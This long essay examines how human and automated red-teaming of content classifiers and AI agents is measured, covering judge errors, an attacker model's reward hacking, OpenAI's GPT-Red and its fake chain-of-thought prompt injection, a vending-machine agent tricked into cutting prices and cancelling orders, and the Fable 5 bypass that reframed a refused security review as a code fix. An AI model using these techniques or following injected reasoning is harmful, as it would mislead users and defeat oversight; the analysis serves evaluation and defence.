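Attacks on offensive language classifiers are especially hard to automate because replacing an offensive word with a polite synonym removes the offence. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, dealt with this by learning from people who had already evaded moderation. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers flagged. The remaining 8.5 million probably included many that users or moderators had caught but software had missed. From these, their program learned which odd spellings and slang terms people use in place of offensive words. They then showed 50 altered tweets to crowdworkers, who judged that 62% kept the full meaning and another 34% kept part of it. The method's attack success rate would differ considerably depending on whether the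 partial cases counted as successes.

A lax check can also make one attack look better than another. Morris and colleagues compared the search methods of two word-substitution attacks under the same limits on changes in meaning. The method from the attack with the lower published success rate did better. The other attack's higher published rate had been achieved with looser limits. The researchers also found that adding the looser attack's output to a model's training data lowered the model's accuracy, while adding output that had passed stricter checks did not. Generating training data is one of the main reasons to automate, so a developer who uses lax checks may make the classifier worse.

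### Fooling the judge

Newer attacks often rewrite the whole text, so there may be no original to compare it with word by word. Testers then have another language model judge whether the result still breaks the policy or whether a chatbot's answer was really harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool these judges, which are also machine-learning models, just as it fools the target.

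Nasr and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they tested a defence called StruQ. The attacker had to make a model produce a particular phrase, and its reward depended on how likely the model was to do so. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repetition, but revealed very little about the defence. The researchers responded by checking all their successful attacks by hand.

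When real bypasses are rare, even random errors by the judge can make many of the reported bypasses false. Suppose that 1,000 rewritten texts get past a classifier and only 100 of them are still abusive. A judge that is right 90% of the time would accept 90 of those, along with 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of the reported bypasses would be false. Training can make this worse, because an attacker that is rewarded for the judge's mistakes will produce more of the texts the judge gets wrong.

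The choice of judge matters most when the target is itself a content classifier. Beutel and colleagues, who were attacking a chatbot, averaged the verdicts of two judges, OpenAI's moderation model and a language model answering a specific question about the attack's goal. They would have needed a different arrangement to test the moderation model itself, because a judge with the same blind spots as the target would rate every successful disguise as harmless, and the program would discard the attacks it was meant to find. An independent judge helps, but people still need to read a sample of what it accepts and rejects.

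### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, shows how much reinforcement learning has advanced since these experiments. It is a language model that attacks other language models through prompt injection, so its targets are AI assistants and agents, not classifiers that moderate posts. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training.

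OpenAI built a large set of realistic scenarios. Each one specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. Training discards failed attacks and builds on successful ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the system makes far more attempts than any human team could.

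OpenAI calls the method self-play because the target models were learning at the same time as GPT-Red. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection. The targets, a varied group of language models, earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks, so they could not earn it by refusing to do anything.

Self-play also pushes the attacker to change its methods. Against a fixed target, an attacker can keep earning rewards with one trick that works. In self-play, the defenders learn to resist that trick, so the attacker has to find another. OpenAI says this pressure forced GPT-Red to develop stronger and more diverse attacks. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in many more scenarios than human testers did, and that training on its attacks made the company's next model much more resistant.

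One test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had been prompted to attack but not trained for it. Both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that neither had practised on. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens, which suggests that its training added something that prompting alone does not.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's actions, and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price. It also cancelled another customer's order. Practising on a simulation avoids the limits on querying a deployed system, but building one requires a good deal of knowledge about that system.

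Success in these scenarios is also unusually easy to verify, for example by checking whether the price in the vending machine changed. Deciding whether a reworded insult is still an insult takes judgement, so a version of GPT-Red for content moderation would need a much better judge than the ones described above.

### Does automation find new kinds of attack?

The usual complaint about automated testing is that it produces thousands of variations on well-known tricks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges much of this, describing automated methods as tending either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work.

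Beutel and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning rewards success, so an attacker that finds something that works repeats it with little variation. Prompting a language model produces more variety, but most of the resulting attacks fail because they aren't adapted to the target. The researchers therefore used a language model to list many different goals, each with its own test of success, and then used reinforcement learning to find attacks that achieved them. The attacker still settled on a small set of tactics, so they added a reward for using a style unlike its previous attempts. This produced considerably more diverse attacks than earlier methods, although a varied set of attacks can still consist entirely of known techniques.

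Lal and colleagues ran a test closer to discovery, in which a program had to produce a kind of harm missing from its examples. They used news forum comments that people had labelled with five kinds of harm, and hid one kind at a time. For example, the program received 25 toxic comments without any threats, and succeeded if it produced a comment that contained a threat and that Perspective missed. Their method, Discover-Adapt, prompts a language model to name a kind of abuse and then rewrite the comment to fit it. They compared it with swapping synonyms and with Polyjuice, an older rewriting tool.

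| Hidden kind of harm | Synonym swaps | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 0% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Insult | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Obscene | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Threat | 0% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

The figures are shares of generated comments that met both conditions. Discover-Adapt never exceeded 5%, and the older tool had the highest figure in the table. Polyjuice got between 35% and 49% of its comments past Perspective, but it was held back because it mostly stayed with the kinds of abuse it had started from.

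These numbers are rough. They come from small samples, and the 5.0% has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. A language model classified the kind of harm in each comment, and its accuracy on human-labelled comments was only 76% to 86%. It labelled 34% of the synonym-swapping cases as obscene, which seems high for a method that only replaces words with synonyms. PaLM 2 is also several generations old, so the 5.0% is poor evidence of what a current model could do.

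Here too, "new" means only new to the program, since forum moderators already know about threats and identity attacks. As Lal and colleagues mention, a platform can give the program its existing list of forbidden abuses. The result is more worrying for harms that aren't on the list yet, because a program that stays close to its starting examples is unlikely to find them.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues looked for new techniques among those their search attack had tried. Without specific guidance from a person, the attack had used encodings, misspellings, other languages, poems, computer code and fake system logs. "At a glance", they wrote, they saw no completely new strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet, though they did not count systematically. The same search still broke most of the defences they aimed it at. Failing against known techniques is a serious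 problem for a classifier's owner, even if the attack finds no new ones.

GPT-Red is the best counterexample so far. OpenAI says an early version found "a novel class" of prompt injection, which it calls Fake Chain-of-Thought. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack plants text that imitates this reasoning, and the model treats it as its own. This differs from rewording or encoding a request. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

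People seem to have had the idea first, however. Tom's Hardware's *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe* reports that an attack called CoT Forgery won a 2025 red-teaming contest for one of OpenAI's open models. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, a prize-winning participant, writes that the entry by Charles Ye and a teammate added made-up deliberations about an invented policy to the user's prompt. OpenAI dates GPT-Red's precursors to the six months before July 2026, which would make the contest entry older. The two attacks rest on the same idea, though the contest entry differs in being a jailbreak that a user types in.

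OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red could have picked up the idea from published accounts of the contest. If it picked up the idea there, this is another case of a machine refining a human trick, though a very effective one. If it didn't, the program independently reached an idea good enough to win a contest among people, and OpenAI could have found the weakness even if nobody had published it. Independent discovery would answer much of the complaint about repetition for prompt injection, but it would not show that a program can recognise an insult that an online community has recently invented.

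## Which method finds more bypasses

Researchers have directly compared human and automated attackers several times since 2024, with conflicting results. In the four comparisons below, people did better in two and programs did better in two. All four tested chatbots or AI agents, some with a classifier attached, and none tested moderation of posts.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack chatbots with added protection against jailbreaks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, examined 400 days of logs from Crucible, a free website where visitors try to make chatbots reveal secrets or break other rules. Nasr and colleagues ran their contest and their automated search on some of the same AI agents. OpenAI compared attacks by GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play,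 with attacks people had written for an earlier contest.

| Comparison | Target | People | Automated attack | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Chatbots with added defences | Over 70% | Under 10% | Harmful requests |
| Mulla and colleagues, April 2025 | Chatbots guarding secrets | 47.6% | 69.5% | One user's whole effort on one challenge |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | AI agents, most with a defence | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Scenarios |
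| OpenAI, July 2026 | An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 | 13% | 84% | Scenarios |

The percentages in different rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attackers. Even within a row, the two methods were rarely tested under the same conditions.

### Who chooses to automate

Crucible's logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. About 2% of single attempts worked, but users who kept going solved 49% of the challenges they tried. Mulla and colleagues therefore compared whole efforts, counting everything one user did on one challenge as one effort. Users ran some kind of script in 347 efforts, about 5% of the total, and solved the challenge in 69.5% of them, compared with 47.6% of the efforts done entirely by hand.

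Users chose their own method, though. Writing a script takes skill and patience, so those who did it were probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions.

The way Mulla and colleagues distinguished manual from automated testing adds to the problem. The logs didn't record who was using a script, so they inferred it from behaviour, using simple rules, a trained classifier and finally two language models. One of the initial rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual. A visitor who typed three prompts and left would therefore usually count as a failure of manual testing, while a script that failed that quickly would rarely be recognised as a script. Visitors who gave up early may have been common, since 41% of users never solved anything.

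Another bias works against automation, because people tend to save scripts for hard challenges. They have little reason to write one for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. Comparing the methods within each challenge reduces this effect, and automation still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30. But many of these comparisons rest on very few people. On two challenges, only one automated effort succeeded.

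Manual efforts were faster when they succeeded, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. This difference too partly reflects which challenges people chose to automate, but two examples from the logs suggest that the methods also suit different problems. One user got a chatbot's secret on the twelfth try by reframing the request as a guessing game. On another challenge, a script tried 613 small variations on a database query without success before the next one revealed the protected data, and few people would have continued that long by hand.

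The logs are good evidence that persistence leads to more bypasses, and scripts make it easier to persist. But we can't tell from the logs whether the same person would have found more bypasses with a script than in the same number of hours of manual testing.

### One tester or five hundred

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. Their contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, shared 29 prompt-injection scenarios with their automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%).

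The 100% is a pooled score, which credits people with a scenario if anyone at all succeeded. Pooling can turn weak individual results into a strong collective one. If each tester has a probability p of success and they work independently, the chance that at least one of n testers succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each tester has a 3% chance of finding a bypass, a single tester will almost certainly fail. Ten testers have a 26% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 95% chance. Real testers aren't fully independent, because many have read the same published attacks and will fail in the same places, so the true figure for a hundred would usually be lower.

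The search attack ran only once in each scenario, with up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs and that several independent runs would probably have helped. If every run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs per scenario would solve 97% of them. But if the program could never solve the nine scenarios where it failed, extra runs would add nothing. The truth is probably between these extremes, so it is unclear how much of the 31-point gap comes from human ability and how much from the number of tries.

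Query counts have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues describe people as collectively more efficient and report that the best participant needed as few as 50 queries. But if 200 people each make 50 queries on a scenario, they make 10,000 in total, over twelve times the program's budget.

Comparing the program with individual entrants gives a much closer result. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. These three may have put more work into some scenarios than others, whereas the program had the same budget for each.

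Which score matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between hiring one tester and running one program should look at individual results. A platform with millions of users should care more about the pooled score, because one person who finds a bypass can publish it. The two scores can differ widely. In Anthropic's public demonstration, 339 people together cleared all eight questions, but only four of them, about 1%, did so alone.

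A pooled score also depends heavily on whether a few talented people take part. The contest behind OpenAI's comparison had 464 participants in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies five main groups of nearly identical attacks from the contest that worked across several scenarios. In four of these groups, every attack came from a single user. The largest group covered 21 of the 41 scenarios, and without the user behind it, the human results would have looked weaker.

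### Attempts or scenarios

In the same contest, success rates differed greatly depending on whether they were measured per attempt or per scenario. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. Only 8.5% of attempts against it worked, but people broke it in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant. Attempts against it worked 0.5% of the time, and people broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A reader who saw only the per-attempt rates might conclude that both models were fairly safe.

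The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack on a model as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all tries and 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used all tries as the denominator, which is the stricter choice.

Automated attacks tend to look weak when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, because they make so many low-effort attempts, but strong when measured by the share of scenarios in which they find a bypass. The comparison also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so the human testers would have found fewer bypasses if it had ended a week earlier.

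Success rates per submission can be misleading even when they all come from the same contest. Nasr and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta for detecting prompt injections. Contestants attacked six models in one scenario, with and without the classifier, and were not told that any defence might be present. The figures are the shares of submissions that succeeded.

| Model | With PromptGuard | Without it | Difference in percentage points |
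|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.8% | 9.3% | +14.5 |
| Grok 4 | 8.9% | 1.5% | +7.4 |
| Command A Reasoning | 12.0% | 5.4% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 7.8% | 4.7% | +3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 1.0% | 0.6% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 1.3% | 1.4% | −0.1 |

Five of the six models appeared easier to attack with the classifier than without it, probably because people submitted different attacks in the two conditions. The classifier itself is unlikely to be the cause, since its only effect should be to stop some attacks. An attack that gets past the classifier and fools the model should usually have fooled the model without the classifier too.

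The contest's rules made this quite likely. Entrants scored more points for shorter attacks, and the shortest successful one on each challenge earned $200, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of the same attack. Each could count as another success. One skilled contestant doing this on the protected model could raise its success rate considerably, while many beginners attacking the unprotected model would lower that model's rate. Some entrants may also have practised on one version before moving to the other. The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance.

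Another detector, from the company Protect AI, gave a similar result to PromptGuard. The success rate rose for four models and stayed at zero for the other two. The automated search did no better with PromptGuard than without it, on the same budget.

A rate per submission therefore depends on who took part, how often they tried and what they did after succeeding, as well as on the strength of the defence. To isolate the detector's effect, the researchers could have replayed the same attacks with and without it. They could also have randomly assigned people to the two versions and measured how long each person took to find a first bypass, since later submissions can't change that time.

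### What each side could see, and when

Li and colleagues' 2024 result reflects differences in the kind of attack as much as differences between people and programs. Their testers could read each reply and approach the forbidden request gradually over a conversation, while the automated attacks that had produced the single-digit success rates sent only one message. The study showed that the chatbots were much weaker than those rates indicated, but a program that could also hold a conversation might have shown the same thing.

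Such programs soon appeared. In GOAT, a language model is given seven kinds of attack and uses the target's latest response to reason about which to try next. Pavlova reports in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* that GOAT succeeded on 94% of the test requests against GPT-4o, given ten tries at each. This figure and the "over 70%" from Li and colleagues come from different tests on different targets, so they don't show that GOAT was better than people. But they do show that the single-digit figure was due more to the automated attacks of the time than to automation in general.

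Feedback also explains part of GPT-Red's large lead over people. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red, the researchers took scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones. The human score appears to be the average success rate of the attacks already in the dataset. OpenAI's announcement makes the comparison sound more like a head-to-head contest, because it describes people and GPT-Red as independently proposing attacks against GPT-5.1.

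GPT-Red could test its drafts on the target, GPT-5.1, and revise them before choosing a final attack. Contestants could also test theirs, but they had 13 models to choose from, so many probably developed their attacks against other models. OpenAI also prompted GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's special training, to write attacks for the same scenarios. It did about as well as the human average without access to the target, and much better with access. Much of the gap between 13% and 84% may therefore come from being able to practise on the target.

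The 13% is probably not a pooled score either. In the original contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any model. GPT-5.1 was also in the contest, so people's combined efforts must have broken it in a larger share. GPT-Red might still have beaten the combined human score, but by much less than 71 points. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people might find scenarios or classes of attack that it never tries.

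The age of the attacker and the target also matters. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used it to attack GPT-5.1, a considerably older model. In the same setting, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on its attacks. Crucible's logs end in March 2025, and the program that Nasr and colleagues ran used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. Automated attackers have changed a great deal since late 2025, whereas human contestants may have changed little apart from having better tools.

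In work on chatbots rather than AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had succeeded on classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

Programs seem to be catching up with people. Nine months after Nasr and colleagues found that people did better, OpenAI's GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in most of the contest's scenarios. For prompt injection, a well-resourced owner should now expect a trained attack program to find more bypasses than a typical individual tester would. We have much less reason to assume this for content moderation, because OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations and on jailbreaks of content policies, which are closer to what a moderation tester does.

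### People choose and machines search

The argument for combining the methods is that people can decide what to look for and programs can try it in hundreds of forms. Pavlova presents GOAT this way, as a tool that stress-tests known risks so that human testers can spend their time on new ones.

Nasr and colleagues find support for this division in the history of computer security. Attackers have long used automated tools, but the best attacks have rarely come from algorithms alone, except on problems that someone can turn into a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Image classifiers were another exception. A program can adjust an image in tiny steps and measure how the classifier responds, so researchers could find more failures with a short program than any person would. Text is harder to search because a small change in wording can alter its effect unpredictably. A person can narrow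 the program's search by suggesting a promising kind of disguise.

Information about the defence can help in the same way. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against the MELON defence, and 95% of the time after Nasr and colleagues gave the attack a full description of how MELON worked. Similarly, OpenAI says GPT-Red responds well to examples and broad guidance on strategy. In both cases, a person had to choose what information to give the program.

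The most direct evidence that tools help human testers comes from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody got hurt, and paid contractors to find injuries that it missed. The contractors sometimes worked unaided and sometimes used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested changes. Contractors using the tool still judged whether the edited passage described an injury.

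| | Average time to find a failure, unaided | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time contractors took to find a failure by about a third on the original classifier and about two-fifths on the version trained on earlier attacks. The time saved per failure grew from 7 minutes to 18, so the tool became more useful as failures became harder to find. If these averages held, 100 hours of paid testing on the later classifier would find about 136 failures without the tool and about 231 with it, though some would be near-copies of each other.

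The experiment is a limited guide to current practice. It didn't include a fully automated attacker, so it shows that people using the tool beat unaided people, but not that they would beat a program alone. The classifier had one narrow task, and the tool had access to information from inside the classifier. An outside tester could build a weaker version of the tool if the service returned scores.

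Mulla and colleagues recommend using human creativity to find a strategy and automation to carry it out, but the evidence for this in Crucible's logs is weaker than they suggest. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. Mixing may not have caused the lower rate. Someone who solves a challenge with the first script has no need to try anything else, while someone who is stuck will try both methods, so the mixed group probably contains more of the difficult cases. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against combining methods.

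People also influence automated tests through the instructions they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the tester to decide what counted as harm.

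To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one to target a particular harm. The rewrites covered three broad areas of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each version and used them on five open models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. The attacking model, its method of refining attacks and the judge stayed the same throughout.

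Attacks succeeded more often with very general or very specific descriptions of the harm than with descriptions in between. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, while those that explicitly defined the harm had lower ones. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

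The original instructions were written for people, but every attacker in the experiment was a machine, so human testers might react differently. The results still matter for comparing human and automated testing. If the human testers get a page of examples and the program gets one sentence, some of the difference in their scores may come from the instructions. Instructions can also limit what an automated test finds. If the owner of a moderation classifier instructs a program to look for threats, it may find thousands of disguised threats without revealing that the same classifier misses blackmail. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a test's designers decide in advance what range of risks it covers.

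OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with both human-written and automated attacks. It replayed a set of prompt injections that people had written for the 2025 contest, and none succeeded, although a grading error made one appear to. It also had GPT-Red generate new attacks in scenarios from the same contest, and a small share of those worked.

This result doesn't show that automated testing is better than human testing, because the human attacks were old and GPT-Red could adapt. Replaying the human attacks provides a check that GPT-Red can't, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and might have learned to resist their particular patterns. New human attacks would be a stronger check, and OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red.

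### What a fair comparison would need

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because automated red teaming had no standard way of comparing methods, and they used it to run 18 methods against 33 models and defences. Comparing programs with people is harder because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a program can make many more attempts than a person and still take less time. If both are limited to 800 queries, the program loses most of that advantage, but if both have a week, the program might make millions of queries.

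It would be better to compare the methods on equal budgets of money and report working hours as well. For moderation, a researcher could fix one version of a classifier at the threshold its owner uses and choose 30 kinds of violating content, some easy to disguise and some hard. The researcher would randomly assign testers to work by hand or with a tool, so that the most determined people didn't all end up in one group. The automated program would get as much computing as the same money could buy, after subtracting a share of its training cost.

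The human testers and the program would need the same instructions and the same feedback from the classifier, so if the program could see scores, the people would have to see them too. A separate test in which both sides saw only "blocked" or "allowed" would also be worth running, because many outsiders see only that. Human judges who didn't know whether a person or the program wrote a text would decide whether it still broke the policy.

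The program would also need several independent runs. The researcher could then compare one person with one run, and a group of 20 people with 20 runs, without mixing individual and pooled scores. For each kind of content, the researcher would report the cost and time of the first bypass, and include attempts that found none within the budget. Counting the different weaknesses each side found would be just as important. A program that finds one misspelling and applies it to 10,000 posts produces more bypasses than a person who finds five unrelated gaps in the classifier, but the person has shown the owner more weaknesses to fix.

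## What one bypass shows about a classifier

A single bypass proves that a classifier can fail, but people disagree about how much more it proves. The strictest standard comes from computer security. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which fails against any adaptive attack "cannot be considered robust". They were testing whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break, so they assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat in a day is not secure. The standard is strict because attackers choose what to send. A platform may catch 99.9% of disguised threats, but someone who finds a wording among the other 0.1% can keep using it and share it.

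Companies that run classifiers tend to ask how severe a bypass is. Anthropic considers most bypasses narrow, in that they unlock one behaviour, often a fairly harmless one, and reveal little about the rest of the system.

A classifier's region of failure is the set of all possible violating texts that would get past it. The security reading depends on whether an attacker can reach this region, and one bypass shows that they can. The severity reading depends on how large the region is and how much harm the texts in it could do. One bypass is only a single point in the region, so it doesn't show how large the region is. A misspelt slur that gets through might be the only spelling that works or one of thousands.

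Even as a security finding, a bypass needs to be repeatable. Nasr and colleagues describe the usual security standard as whether the strongest attackers can "reliably" construct attacks. A tester who got one forbidden answer from a chatbot and can't get another has only weak evidence of a usable attack.

### The Fable 5 episode

The two readings came into conflict in June 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners and offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to block the most dangerous uses.

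Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the classifiers. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to read their paper, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code containing flaws they had planted. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to fix the code instead, and it did. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. Anthropic later said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

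Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on June 11 in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models were a concern. On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and a source close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

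That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national without approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The US government had never explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

Giving the administration's account, White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none had reached the level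 of Mythos.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies also called officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Nolan also mentions a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

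Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the night of the shutdown, called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that thousands of hours of testing before launch had produced no universal bypass. It argued that if regulators recalled models over findings like this one, no company could release a new model. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

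Moussouris denied that the technique was a bypass. In her view, finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed any risk from attackers using it. Her account is the most detailed available from outside the companies, though Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

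### What the Amazon finding proved

From a security standpoint, Amazon's researchers found nothing new. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, notes that Fable 5's documentation already described a successful attack by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. If a bypass were enough to justify withdrawing a model, the government would have to withdraw all of them.

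The real dispute was therefore about severity, and Anthropic's evidence is stronger on what Amazon's researchers obtained than on what the technique could obtain. All the code flaws in the experiment were already known, because they were either public or planted. Weaker models could find them too, so the researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5. But the comparison doesn't show what the same request would have produced on code with obscure flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find, which would have to be tested separately.

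The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss as routine. After the episode, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which classes exploit development as high-risk. But a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop, so the same code can serve a defender or an attacker.

The government worried about much more than Amazon had tested. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that officials feared prompts that could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks, bioweapons "and other bad things". A bypass that involves repairing code is no evidence that the classifier for biology questions can also be bypassed.

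Anthropic trained a new classifier in consultation with the government, which lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. The remaining cases matter because an attacker can retry. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the repair and considered both versions extremely strong.

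The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned that nobody could "meaningfully" fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but the repair interfered with the kind of work she wanted to protect.

### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

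Anthropic sorts bypasses into three kinds, based partly on its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. The moderation examples below are invented.

| Kind of bypass | What gets through | A comparable case in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Something from the safety margin, or an ambiguous request | A harsh but permitted joke that the classifier usually flags |
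| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | One misspelling of one slur |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | One disguise that hides almost any threat or slur |

Anthropic used the first row for every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June. Many of these cases are not strictly bypasses, because the classifier would have been wrong to block them.

A classifier with a wider safety margin blocks more harmless material, so a simple count of bypasses can mislead because some may only let harmless material through. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall, who writes for the AI bug-bounty company 0DIN, treats 11 as a minimum because the shutdown cut the testing short. The drop from 91 to 11 still suggests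 progress against known attacks, but it doesn't show whether the 11 were minor or serious.

How much a narrow bypass matters also depends on the harm. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a weapons project that has several steps. Their most successful tester had obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they gave an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers for all N steps is

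0.6ᴺ

For ten steps, this is about 0.6%. A bypass that works on one step therefore gives the attacker only a small part of what the project needs. But a threat sent to another user does its full harm once one message gets through, so moderators have less reason than Anthropic to be relaxed about narrow bypasses.

### Scoring severity

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has four criteria:

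- **Capability gain.** How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability.** How easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

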